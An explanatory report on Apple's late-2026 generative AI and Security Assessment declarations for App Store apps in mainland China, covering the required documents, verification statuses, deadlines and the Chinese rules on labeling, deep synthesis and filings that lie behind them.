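# Apple's Generative AI Compliance Declarations for Apps in Mainland China

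## What changed in November 2026, and who is involved?

In November 2026, Apple added two generative AI compliance declarations to App Store Connect, the online tool developers use to submit and manage apps. Developers must declare whether their apps in mainland China offer services that generate or alter content with AI, and whether they have features that require a Security Assessment, a Chinese review of a service's security risks. A developer who answers yes must supply proof of regulatory clearance. To stay on the mainland China store, which excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, existing apps need completed and verified declarations by January 31, 2027, according to Apple's developer help page *View China mainland compliance information*. An app that fails the check can still be offered in every other country its developer has chosen.

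English-language coverage began by November 17, when TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) summarized a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home. TechNode described a deadline for existing apps "covered by the requirements", but Apple requires both declarations for every app on the mainland store. Even the developer of a basic calculator app must therefore complete the form, answering no to both.

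Apple announced a separate set of declarations in the same month. *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions* (Levytam, 2026) describes questions about dating, romantic companions and location sharing, which all developers worldwide must answer by January 12, 2027.

### How an app reaches an iPhone

A developer first joins the Apple Developer Program, Apple's membership program for people and companies that make apps. The person who signs up becomes the Account Holder and can give colleagues access to the tool under different roles, as Apple's *App Store Connect* explains. Only an Account Holder or an Admin can make the declarations for mainland China.

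Next the developer uploads a build, which is a packaged version of the app. Apple's *App Store Connect Help* lists several programs for this, including Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps. The developer also chooses where to sell the app, from 175 countries or regions. Apple's *Manage availability for your app on the App Store* says a developer can select all of them or only some. Each has its own storefront, and customers see the one for the country set in their Apple Account, so a visitor to Shanghai whose account is set to Japan still shops in the Japanese store.

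Apple then puts every app and every update through App Review before release. On average it reviews 90% of submissions in under 24 hours, according to Apple's *App Review*. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) quotes an Apple statement describing AI systems that flag suspicious patterns and questionable changes so that human reviewers can concentrate on harder cases. Apple uses this software because of the volume of submissions, which reached 9.1 million reviewed and 2.09 million rejected in 2025, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Nearly a quarter of the rejected submissions violated the legal section of Apple's guidelines.

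Apple already asked some developers for documents at this stage. A gambling app, for example, needs a license, and an app that works with medical hardware needs regulatory clearance wherever it is offered. The Chinese declarations extend this practice to AI. Because the store sets availability by country, an app can pass App Review and go live in Brazil and Germany but stay unavailable in mainland China until Apple has verified its documents.

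### Why Apple is the gatekeeper

For practical purposes, the App Store is the only source of iPhone apps in mainland China. Apple allows alternative app marketplaces in the European Union, where developers who want to use them sign an addendum to their contract, but it doesn't offer this option on the mainland. Owners of other phones have more choice because Tencent, Huawei and other Chinese companies run their own app stores, as MacRumors' *Apple Adopts Tighter Chinese App Store Rules, Closing Foreign App Loophole* (2023) noted. A company that cannot get onto the mainland App Store can still offer its service on a website, but without the App Store's search, payments and updates.

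Some Chinese developers object to this arrangement. In June 2026, a group of 48 asked regulators to investigate Apple over its fees and restrictive distribution rules (Mendes, 2026, *Chinese developers file antitrust complaint against Apple over App Store fees*). Apple had already agreed to lower its commissions after talks with Chinese regulators, but according to Global Neighbours it kept its ban on third-party payment systems.

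A company with that much control gives a government a convenient way to enforce its rules. In 2026, for example, Apple notified a developer that a Chinese ministry had found that the developer's app violated rules on personal information (*Communication Message*). If the developer did not fix the app by April 20, the ministry would declare it illegal and demand that Apple remove it from the China store. Apple also cited its own guidelines, which require developers to obey the law wherever they offer an app.

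Formal takedown demands from mainland Chinese authorities are fairly rare. In 2025 they led Apple to remove 196 apps, compared with 1,213 for Russia and 335 for Vietnam, and Apple removed the apps only in the country concerned. A takedown also happens after people have had the app on their phones, whereas the declarations add a check when an app is listed. They cover every app on the mainland store, not only those an official has singled out.

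Apple does other administrative work for the Chinese state through the same tool. For example, it reports tax-related information about mainland developers to the State Taxation Administration, as described in Apple's *Manage information for State Council Decree No. 810*.

### The Chinese authorities

The most important of the three Chinese bodies involved is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which China Daily's *China's records growth in internet users and AI technology* (2025) calls the country's top internet regulator. The CAC oversees online content and keeps the official registries of algorithms and generative AI services. Each entry in these registries has a filing number, which Apple asks for when a developer answers yes to the AI question. The registry of generative AI services held 346 services in March 2025 and, according to TechNode (2025), 538 by August of that year.

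Apple now checks other companies for a kind of clearance that it had to obtain for its own product four months earlier. On July 15, 2026, the CAC published the filings of seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, according to *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) by 网易数码, the technology desk of the Chinese portal NetEase.

The Ministry of Public Security is China's police ministry. For the Security Assessment, it runs the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, the website from which developers must get the proof that Apple asks for. The CAC also regulates this area. Huawei's list of relevant rules for developers in its app store includes a joint notice from the two bodies calling for closer security assessment of voice-based social apps and deepfake technology, software that fakes a person's face or voice.

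The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and the technology industry. It issued the warning about personal information described above, and in July 2023 it issued rules requiring app operators to register with the government before a store may carry their apps. Its role in the new declarations is small. Apple refers developers with questions about them to the CAC or the security platform, and does not mention MIIT.

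### What counts as generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, using patterns learned from a very large number of examples. A chatbot that answers a question about a rash and a tool that turns a typed sentence into a picture are both generative AI. A spam filter is not, because it only sorts existing messages.

AI-generated or synthetic content is a broader category because it also includes real material that AI has altered, such as a selfie in which an app has aged the face or a voice message changed to sound like a celebrity. Apple's examples are chatbots, image or video generation, and voice and face alteration. A photo editor can therefore fall under the rules even if it has no chat window and nobody would think of it as an AI product.

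People in China mostly use generative AI for everyday tasks. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, gives results from a survey by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which compiles the country's internet statistics. In the survey, 76% of users had generative AI answer questions, 47.8% used it for pictures or video, 37.6% for text, and 32.5% for work summaries, meeting minutes and slides. The percentages overlap because one person can use it for several purposes.

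### Building a model and calling one

Generative AI produces its output with a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted, by training on huge amounts of data, until the outputs are useful. A model that works mainly with language is called a large language model. Training a good one takes so much money and computing power that few companies do it, and far more make apps that use someone else's model.

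Suppose a small studio makes an app that suggests recipes based on ingredients the user types in. The app sends the ingredients, often through the studio's own server, to a company that runs a model in a data center. The model produces a recipe, and the company sends it back to the app. Developers describe this as "calling" the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program can make requests of another. The studio pays for each request, but it never has a copy of the model and may know very little about how the owner trained it.

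The recipe app and the model company's own chatbot look much alike to the user, but they require different paperwork. A company with its own model can give Apple its own filing details, whereas the studio also needs a document in which the model's owner authorizes the studio by name to use it. If a developer's supplier has no entry in the Chinese registry or will not sign such a document, the developer cannot solve the problem through programming.

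Some companies, such as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, train models, offer their own apps to the public and sell other developers access to their models. Apps can also use a model that runs on the phone itself. Apple promotes this through its Foundation Models framework, which lets apps use the language model at the core of Apple Intelligence offline and free of charge, according to *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion as developers continue to thrive* (2026). The model still belongs to someone other than the app's developer.

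### The size of the market

Nearly 167 million people a week visited the App Store in China in 2025, according to a study by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and the research firm Analysis Group, reported in China Daily's *Chinese developers boost Apple App Store* (2026). That is a little under a fifth of the weekly visitors Apple counts worldwide. The study put billings and sales through the store's apps at 4 trillion yuan ($596.8 billion), about double the 2020 figure.

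About 91% of that total, 3.7 trillion yuan, came from physical goods and services, such as groceries, meals, and things people buy in shopping apps. In-app advertising made up 212 billion yuan. Digital goods and services, which would include a subscription to an AI app, made up 149 billion yuan, or roughly $22 billion. Apple takes no commission on more than 95% of the total, so the money at risk from a missed deadline is mostly the developers' own. Much of it belongs to retailers and delivery companies that may have added an AI shopping assistant as a minor feature.

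China is also a big part of Apple's worldwide business by this measure. In *Chinese developers help support thriving Apple App Store system*, Ma (2025) put the mainland figure for 2024 at $539 billion out of $1.3 trillion, ahead of $406 billion for the United States. These figures warrant some caution because Apple has an interest in large numbers. Apple supported Analysis Group's study of the global store for 2025, according to iDrop News' *Apple Touts a Staggering $1.4 Trillion App Store Ecosystem*, although the study's economists describe the conclusions as their own.

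China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June 2026, according to CNNIC figures reported in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). That was up from 515 million a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), and about 249 million at the end of 2024. CNNIC now puts the adoption rate above 50%. The figures fit only a share of the whole population, though news reports sometimes describe the rate as a share of internet users. The 602 million users at the end of 2025, reported in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), were 42.8% of some 1.4 billion people.

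These people use all kinds of devices, and many do not own an iPhone. The research firm QuestMobile, which measures app use, found a lower number, 499 million monthly users of "AI-native" apps in May 2026. ByteDance's Doubao led with 382 million, followed by Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million and DeepSeek with 130 million, as TechNode (2026) reported. QuestMobile left out AI features inside other apps and those that phone makers build in. The two counts use different methods, but part of the gap probably comes from people who use generative AI inside an app they installed for another purpose.

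Such apps are common. According to Apple, more than 40 of the top 100 apps on the App Store worldwide had consumer AI features in 2025. If the mainland's top 100 is at all similar, many of its best-known apps will have to answer yes.

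## What must developers declare and prove to Apple?

Developers must make both declarations separately for each app on the mainland store, using the app's App Compliance page in App Store Connect. An Account Holder or Admin selects the app, clicks App Compliance under the General heading in the sidebar, and then clicks Edit next to "AI-Generated or Synthetic Content" or "Security Assessment". They then follow Apple's prompts and answer yes or no about what the app offers in mainland China.

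An older Chinese requirement took much less work. According to an earlier version of the same help page, *View Mainland China compliance information*, Apple displays the Chinese name and official registration code of any organization based in mainland China on its apps' product pages. Apple takes both automatically from the organization's record at Dun & Bradstreet, a business data firm. The new declarations also apply to developers in other countries, and developers must collect the documents themselves.

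### The AI declaration

A developer who answers yes to the AI question enters a filing number and the matching registered name. Apple accepts a filing for either a large language model or an algorithm, which have separate procedures. Accepting either presumably helps developers of tools such as face editors, which may not use a language model.

The registered name can differ from the name customers know. For example, Apple Intelligence appears as "Apple智能" in the CAC's July notice, republished by Xinhua. Apple asks for the registered name and does not mention translations, so developers would be wise to copy the registry entry exactly.

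If the AI belongs to another company, the developer must also upload an authorization or usage agreement from the technology's owner. Apple has no standard form for this because formats vary between model companies, but the document must contain:

- the registered name and filing number of the model or algorithm;
- the name of the app's developer, explicitly identified as the authorized party;
- the name of the company giving the authorization, which must match the owner listed in the CAC's registry.

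The second item is confusingly worded. Apple asks for "the provider's name", meaning the developer's name, just after using "provider" for the company that supplies the technology.

The studio with the recipe app could fail this check even if it pays for every request it sends to the model. Many companies sell access under standard online terms that do not name the studio. A letter from a reseller would also fail, because the reseller does not own the model. The studio could also have trouble if its founder opened the Apple account in her own name but her company signed the contract with the model's owner. Apple allows the document to name "you or your organization", which may cover her, but a letter that names both would be safer.

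Apple's instructions describe a single filing. They don't specify what a developer should enter for an app that uses one company's model for text and another's for images.

### The Security Assessment declaration

The second declaration is about features rather than models. Apple gives two examples of features that require a Security Assessment: distributing AI-generated or synthetic content, and end-to-end encrypted instant messaging, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message. Apple introduces these examples with "such as", so other features may also require an assessment.

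The answers to the two declarations can differ. The developer of an encrypted messaging app with no AI would answer no to the first and yes to the second. The developer of a simple chatbot would answer yes to the first, but the second is harder to answer because Apple does not define "distributing" and the chatbot may show each reply only to the person who asked for it.

A developer who answers yes here must provide two documents. One is a screenshot from the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, the police ministry's website for these assessments. It must show the app's name, the provider's name and a status of "pass" or "passed review". A developer still waiting for an assessment result therefore cannot complete the declaration.

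The other document is a copy of the completed assessment report, with the same two names and the company's official seal, or chop, which Chinese companies use much as companies elsewhere use an authorized signature. Apple does not offer an alternative for foreign companies without a chop.

Both documents must name the app, so an assessment of a different product from the same company probably won't qualify. Some developers will already have suitable documents. Huawei's app store, for example, has its own review standard for Security Assessment reports.

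Apple asks developers to redact confidential or proprietary information before uploading documents. In a contract with a model company, a developer could black out the price and leave the names and filing number legible. A security report is harder to redact because details of a company's systems may appear throughout. Apple gives no guidance on how much a developer can remove.

### Answering no

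Developers can answer no if their app does not have the feature Apple asks about, or if they have disabled or geoblocked it in mainland China. Geoblocking means switching a feature off for users in a certain country or region. For example, a company could keep the AI assistant in its shopping app available in Europe, switch it off in mainland China and answer no to the AI question. Apple asks for documents only from developers who answer yes.

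How Apple checks a "no" answer is less clear. According to its instructions, a declaration's status changes to Pending Verification once the developer saves it, with no exception for negative answers. But Apple describes verification almost entirely as a review of documents, and an app that answers "no" has none to review. A reviewer who opened the app might notice an undeclared chatbot. Confirming that a geoblock works would require testing the app from mainland China, or from a connection and account that appear to be there. Apple's instructions don't mention such a test or a specific penalty for a false answer.

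### Verification and failure

App Store Connect shows the progress of the declarations with four statuses, which Apple defines as follows:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Missing Info | The developer answered yes but has not provided all the required information or documents. |
| Pending Verification | The developer has provided them, and Apple is reviewing them. |
| Verification Failed | Apple did not accept the information or documents. |
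| Active | Apple accepted them, and the app is eligible for the mainland store. |

App Review can approve a new version of an app even if its declarations fail. In that case, Apple keeps the version off only the mainland China store, so a developer who sells only there has no App Store customers.

A similar requirement already applies in the European Union, where developers must state whether they are traders, meaning that they offer their apps as part of a business. Since February 2025, Apple has removed apps from its EU stores until developers provide this status and Apple verifies it, according to Apple's *Upcoming Requirements*.

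Posts on Apple's developer forum in early December 2026 describe how this can go wrong. One developer's app was meant only for customers in Germany. App Review had approved it twice, but nobody could download it because Apple had been reviewing the developer's trader status since November 27. When the developer tried to ask for help, Apple's contact form rejected the account's email address. A developer in Poland had an app on sale in 148 countries but in none of the 27 EU countries, including Poland, where users had looked for it. These complaints concern a different check and come from only two people, but they show that an app can pass App Review and then wait more than a week for paperwork.

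Apple does not spell out what happens when a developer updates an app already on sale in mainland China before completing the declarations. Suppose a developer needs to release an urgent bug fix in December but is still waiting for authorization from a model's owner. Existing apps have until January 31, so the old version should be able to stay on the store until then. But Apple also writes that an app won't be available in mainland China until Apple has verified the compliance information, and it makes no exception there for updates. Mainland users would most likely keep the old version, with the bug, until the paperwork is complete. A developer with many mainland customers therefore has good reason to finish the declarations before the next update.

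### Corrections, and apps with no update planned

After a failed check, the developer edits and saves the information on the App Compliance page. Apple reviews the correction only when the developer submits the next version of the app to App Review. The app can return to the mainland store once Apple has verified the declarations and approved the app.

To have Apple review a corrected letter, a developer must prepare a new version of the app, even if nothing in the app needs to change. This is a minor delay for a company that updates its app every two weeks, but a bigger problem for a studio that finished its app two years ago and had no plans to update it again.

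Producing that version may take more than changing the version number. Since April 2026, Apple has required developers to build uploaded apps with Xcode 26 or later, and since September it has required iPhone apps to target iOS 13 or later. Old code may need repairs to work with the newer tools. The new version must also pass App Review, where a reviewer could find a problem unrelated to China.

Apple is less clear about whether a first declaration for an existing app requires a new version. It explicitly ties only corrections to the next version. Since the status changes to Pending Verification as soon as a developer saves, Apple may well verify a first declaration without an update. But Apple describes a failed check as if a new version were in review at the same time. The owner of an old calculator app will therefore either spend a few minutes on two negative answers or have to release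 a new version to get them verified.

### How much time developers have

The January 31 deadline falls on a Sunday and applies to verification as well as submission. A developer who uploads every document correctly on January 30 could still miss the deadline if Apple has not finished checking them. Apple does not mention a grace period for apps whose status is Pending Verification.

Apple reviews an average of 90% of submissions in under 24 hours, which suggests there is time for a second attempt, but some developers on its forum reported much longer waits in early December. One had submitted an update to fix a bug that stopped iPhone users from sending more than two voice messages. Nine days later, the update was still in the queue, although Apple had agreed to speed up the review two days earlier. Another developer, who had been trying to publish an app since September, put the average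 wait at 15 days per submission.

People tend to post on such forums when something has gone wrong, so these waits are probably not typical, but they are still worth planning for. A developer who waited 15 days for a first review and another 15 for a corrected one would have to submit the first version by January 1. Withdrawing a submission to change something can lengthen the wait. One developer who did so after a rejection learned from Apple's support staff that the app had gone back into the queue.

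All of this assumes that the developer already has the necessary documents. A company that has not yet applied for a filing or an assessment must also wait for the Chinese authorities to process its application.

### The announcement and the press coverage

Apple announced the change on November 16, 2026, in its release notes for App Store Connect. That left developers 76 days. The note, as copied in Releasebot's *App Store Connect Updates & Release Notes* (2026), was mainly about moving several kinds of permit from the App Information section to the new App Compliance page. These included game licenses, medical device declarations and ICP details, which come from a Chinese registration system for websites and apps. The AI and Security Assessment declarations appeared at the end of the sentence that listed these permits.

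Apple gave no deadline in that note and did not warn that apps could disappear from the mainland store. Developers had to read the help page to learn both. Three days later, Apple did include the January 12 deadline for its new age-rating questions in the release note itself.

The medical device declaration that Apple moved to the new page is much narrower than the Chinese ones. When Apple introduced it in March 2026, it applied to apps in the EU and some neighboring countries, the United Kingdom or the United States, according to Apple's *Release Notes* (2026). In those places, Apple required an answer only for apps in its health, fitness and medical categories and apps whose developers had reported frequent medical or treatment information. Apple could have limited the AI question similarly, for example to apps whose developers had reported using AI.

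TechNode's summary of IT Home's report gave the impression that only some apps are covered, and it was also imprecise about the deadline. TechNode wrote that developers had until January 31 to "submit" the information, so a developer who read only the summary might send the documents on the last day, too late for Apple to verify them.

Apple is partly responsible for the confusion over which apps are covered. It first tells developers to submit declarations and documents "if your app offers any of the following", which suggests that other apps are exempt. It states only in a note further down that all apps on the mainland store must complete the declarations.

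TechNode reported that developers using third-party technology "may need to" submit an authorization, but Apple requires one whenever someone else's technology powers the AI features. TechNode's summary also left out what happens when a check fails. It said developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, but under Apple's text, those who are not ready can add the mainland store later.

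Apple did little to publicize the requirement in the weeks that followed. Releasebot recorded no further release note about the declarations up to November 20. A University of Washington page showing Apple's ten most recent developer headlines in early December included the age-rating questions but not the Chinese declarations. Apple's December 3 list of upcoming requirements also omitted the declarations, though this may mean little because it omitted the January age-rating deadline too. Owners of apps that need no updates have little reason to read release notes, so unless Apple also contacts them directly, some may learn of the rule only when their app is gone from the mainland store.

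## Which Chinese rules make app stores check AI apps?

Apple's question about AI comes most directly from Article 7 of the Labeling Measures, China's rules on marking AI-generated or synthetic content. Since September 1, 2025, app stores have had to require developers to state whether an app offers AI generation or synthesis services when reviewing it for listing. If it does, the store must also verify materials about how the app labels its output.

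Article 7 requires the store to ask and makes no exception for apps that obviously lack AI, which probably explains why even the developer of a calculator has to answer. Apple tells developers that local laws "require you to declare" regulated features, but Article 7 applies to them only indirectly, through Apple.

English versions of the article differ on which services it covers. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, uses "generative AI services". The Chinese text, reproduced alongside an English version in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, uses the broader phrase 人工智能生成合成服务 (AI generation and synthesis services). Apple's wording is close to the Chinese, so the developer of an app that swaps faces in users' own videos would need to answer yes in Apple's declaration.

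Four government bodies issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* on March 7, 2025: the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration. Apple calls the Measures a law, but they are rules that these bodies wrote on the basis of existing laws, and China's legislature did not pass them.

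### Labels that people can see or hear

The Measures followed a series of widely shared fakes. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, people circulated an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble. A few months earlier, videos that imitated the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, had drawn more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs. A CAC official said the new rules should make clear what content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from.

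The Measures use explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in a file's data. A service needs explicit labels if its output could confuse or mislead the public. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lists these services, including chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, voice imitation, face swapping, realistic virtual scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. Most generative AI apps seem to fall under that last, broad category. If a tool makes only minor edits, its developer just has to offer a labeling function and tell users about it.

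The details are in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day as the Measures. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* contains a full translation.

If the recipe studio from earlier adds a feature that draws the finished dish, each picture needs a written notice at an edge or corner. The notice must include "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for generation or synthesis, so "AI生成" ("AI-generated") would pass but a badge with only "AI" would not. The text's height must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, so a 1,080-by-1,440-pixel picture needs text at least 54 pixels high. If users can download the picture, the file must include the notice too.

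The recipe itself is easier to label. The studio could put "AI" in superscript at the start or end of the text, or keep a fuller notice at the bottom of the screen. A cooking video would need a notice on its opening frame, visible for at least two seconds. Audio can include a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

### Labels in the file

An implicit label goes in the file's metadata, the descriptive information inside a picture or recording that most people never look at. For the studio's picture, with an invented name and number, it could look like this:

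```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"RecipeStudio",
"ProduceID":"DISH-000482","ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"RecipeStudio",
"PropagateID":"DISH-000482","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The value 1 means AI generated the picture. ContentProducer is the company that provided the generation service, and ProduceID is the unique number it gave the picture. The two "propagator" fields are for the company that distributes the content, and at first repeat the producer's details. Companies can use the reserved fields for security data, such as a digital signature that reveals tampering.

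The standard's definition of a provider also includes a company that offers AI generation to the public through an API. The studio and its model supplier may therefore need to agree on whose name goes in the label.

If a user posts the picture on a social network, the network must check the metadata. If it finds a 1, it must tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated and enter its own name and number in the propagator fields. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the picture, the network warns viewers that it may be AI-generated and records a 2. If the network itself detects signs of AI, it records a 3.

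Both kinds of label are easy to lose. A user can crop a visible label out of a picture, and a screenshot normally doesn't keep the original metadata. The Measures prohibit maliciously removing labels or offering tools to do so. But an anonymous lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs cautioned that the rules' success may depend on how well labels resist tampering and whether platforms can reliably detect AI content.

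An app store reviewer who finds an unlabeled picture has not necessarily found a violation, because a provider may give users unlabeled output on request if its user agreement sets out the users' responsibilities and it keeps records for at least six months. A store might learn more from the user agreement, where providers must describe their labels. Article 7 does not specify which materials a store has to verify.

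### The older duty to check filings

Article 7 also doesn't mention filing numbers, although a filing number is the first thing Apple asks for after a developer answers yes. The duty to check filings comes from an earlier rule, Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 10, 2023. It requires app stores to check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis services. If a service violates the relevant rules, the store must act promptly, for example by refusing to list the app, issuing a warning, suspending service or removing the app.

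Chinese regulators use "deep synthesis" to mean technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) includes question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech, music generation, face swapping and image enhancement. Chatbots therefore fall under these rules, although regulators issued them on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

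Article 13 also helps explain the January deadline for existing apps. Article 7 of the Labeling Measures covers the review before an app goes on sale or online. Article 13 adds "routine management", which gives a store grounds to check apps it approved years ago.

Among deep synthesis services, Article 19 requires a filing only from those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which broadly means services that people could use to spread opinions or organize others. It also requires filings from "technical supporters", the companies whose technology powers someone else's service. Once their filing is complete, both groups must display its number in their apps and on their websites, so giving it to Apple reveals nothing new.

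Article 20 requires a security assessment when such a service adds a product or function that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Under Article 15, companies that provide tools for generating or editing faces and voices must also assess their security, either themselves or through a professional body.

### The 2022 rules on mobile apps

Stores have broader duties under the Provisions on the Administration of Mobile Internet Applications Information Services, which cover apps with or without AI. The CAC issued the current version in June 2022, and it took effect on August 1. Stores must review apps before listing them, manage them afterward and verify developers' identities, according to *China's new rules regulating mobile apps took effect on 1 August 2022*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. Stores must also register with the local branch of the CAC within 30 days of going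 online. Apps with functions that could influence public opinion need a security assessment.

When an app breaks the rules, the store must take measures such as a warning, suspension or removal. It must also keep records and report the breach to the authorities, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *China Publishes Revised Provisions On The Administration Of Information Services* (2022). If a developer uploaded a forged assessment report, the app could fail the check and Apple might also have to report the forgery.

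The rules also apply to platforms for mini programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one. Tencent's WeChat, for example, is an app on Apple's store, but Tencent has the duties of an app store for the mini programs inside WeChat.

The CAC followed up on the rules with a campaign in December 2022, partly to make distribution platforms take more responsibility for apps, according to an official notice translated in CSET's *Rectifying the Chaos in the Realm of Mobile Internet Application Programs*. The South China Morning Post reported that a list of 26 registered platforms published by the CAC in 2023 included those of Huawei, Samsung and Tencent but not Apple's.

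### What the Interim Measures add

Apple also links to the Interim Measures, which have applied since August 15, 2023, to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, protect what users type in, deal with illegal output and label generated images and video. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Interim Measures do not cover companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

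These rules are the basis for the model filings that Apple accepts. The CAC cited them when it announced the clearance of Apple Intelligence in July 2026, according to 央视新闻.

The Interim Measures do not give app stores any duties. They allow the CAC to have other organizations act against a foreign service that breaks the rules, and these could presumably include app stores. But Apple's duty to check apps before listing them must come from other rules.

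### Which rule supports which document

Apple cites the Labeling Measures for its AI declaration and only "applicable local laws and regulations" for the Security Assessment. It does not mention the Deep Synthesis Provisions, although Article 13 of those provisions fits most of Apple's demands better than anything Apple cites. The table lists the closest rule for each demand.

| Apple's demand | Closest rule | How well it fits |
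|---|---|---|
| Yes or no answer on AI | Labeling Measures, Article 7 | Closely. Stores must ask this. |
| Filing number and registered name | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 13 | Well. Stores must check filings, though the article does not specify how. |
| Authorization from the technology's owner | No direct basis in the rules above | Inference: it connects the developer to another company's filing. |
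| Assessment screenshot and report for AI features | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 13 | Well. Stores must check assessments, though the article does not name these documents. |
| The same documents for encrypted messaging | 2022 rules on mobile apps | Inference: some apps need assessments, and stores must review apps before listing them. |

Huawei's practice supports this reading of Article 13. Its app store asks for the same screenshot and report, and it names the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures among the rules it is implementing. Apple and Huawei have both turned a general duty to check assessments into a request for specific documents.

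The authorization is harder to trace to a rule. Without it, any developer could copy a well-known model's number from the public registry, and Apple could not tell whether the app really used that model. The requirement that providers use foundation models from lawful sources may also have played a part, but it concerns how providers train and adjust their models and does not oblige a store to collect contracts.

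Apple also asks some developers for more than the rules seem to require. Article 19 requires filings only from services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and from their technical supporters. The recipe studio could argue that its app does neither. But Apple asks every developer who answers yes for filing details, and its instructions include no option for AI services that don't need to file.

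Apple asks for less labeling evidence than Article 7 seems to require. A store must verify labeling materials, but Apple does not request a sample picture, a copy of the metadata or the relevant part of the user agreement. Article 12 of the Labeling Measures may explain this, because it requires companies to submit materials about their labels when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Apple may therefore treat a filing number or assessment report as evidence that officials have already seen those materials, though it does not explain its choice.

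If that is Apple's reasoning, it has weaknesses. The CAC had cleared hundreds of services before Article 12 took effect, so some older filings may contain little about labels. A model owner's filing also contains no information about the apps that call the model. The owner could show officials a properly labeled picture, and the recipe studio could then cover the label with its own logo. Apple might notice this during App Review, but its instructions for the declarations do not mention checking labels.

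### What a store risks

None of these rules sets a specific fine for a store that fails to check an app. The Labeling Measures leave regulators to handle violations under other laws and rules. Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions does the same for providers and technical supporters, with heavier penalties for serious consequences, but it doesn't mention stores. The lawyer Zhou Junwu told Legal Business Online that the 2022 rules on mobile apps created no new liability either, because Article 25 also refers violations to the authorities under existing laws.

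Those other laws do not always apply. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires app download services to act when they know that software contains malware or banned information, but an app with a missing filing number may contain neither.

Apple still has a strong reason to comply. The CAC oversees app stores and also runs the filing system through which Apple obtained clearance for its own AI. A dispute over how Apple checks other companies' apps could therefore affect Apple's AI as well as the App Store.

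### Why late 2026?

Neither Apple nor TechNode explains the timing. By November 2026, Article 7 of the Labeling Measures had been in force for more than 14 months and Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions for nearly four years. Regulators issued the Labeling Measures about six months before they took effect, to give companies time to study the rules and build the necessary functions. Apple took much longer than that to add its declarations, then gave existing apps much less than six months to meet its deadline.

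Apple's own clearance is one possible explanation. Until July 2026, Apple would have been asking developers for a kind of proof that its own AI service did not yet have in China. The order of events makes a connection plausible, but Apple has not published anything that confirms one.

Regulators may also have asked Apple to act, though this too is speculation. The 2022 campaign shows that they sometimes press stores to carry out existing duties, and such a request could explain the short deadline.

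The CAC's December 2025 proposed measures on human-like interactive AI, which includes companion chatbots, could also have prompted the change. Apple does not cite these measures, and it asks about companion chatbots only in its worldwide age-rating questions, not in either of its Chinese declarations. Still, the phrase "applicable local laws and regulations" is broad enough to include rules that Apple does not name.

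The Labeling Measures do not explain everything Apple introduced in November. They do not cover encrypted messages between people, yet Apple added a question about them at the same time. Apple may have been catching up on several Chinese requirements at once.

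## How does an AI service get a filing number?

Three Chinese procedures give an AI service an official number, and developers often confuse them. Algorithm filing covers the method a service uses to generate, rank or recommend content. Model filing covers a public generative AI service and the model behind it. Registration covers an app that calls a model someone else has filed. On its form, Apple asks for an algorithm or model filing number and doesn't mention registration.

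| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people | Companies that offer the public a model they trained, modified or run themselves | Companies whose apps directly call a filed model |
| Who handles it | The CAC, through an online filing system | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | The local CAC office |
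| How long it takes | Up to 30 working days once the documents are complete | No fixed limit; it can take several months | No fixed limit, but generally faster |
| Result | An algorithm filing number | A model filing number | A launch number (上线编号) |

A tool that only a company's employees use generally needs neither a model filing nor a registration, because the Interim Measures exempt internal use, as the law firm Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023) explained.

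### Algorithm filing

Algorithm filing is the oldest procedure and comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Those rules also cover news feeds, search rankings and systems that assign work, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). An algorithm filing number therefore doesn't prove that a service generates content. A shopping app may already have one for its product recommendations, but that number would not help answer Apple's AI question if the app's chatbot runs on a different algorithm.

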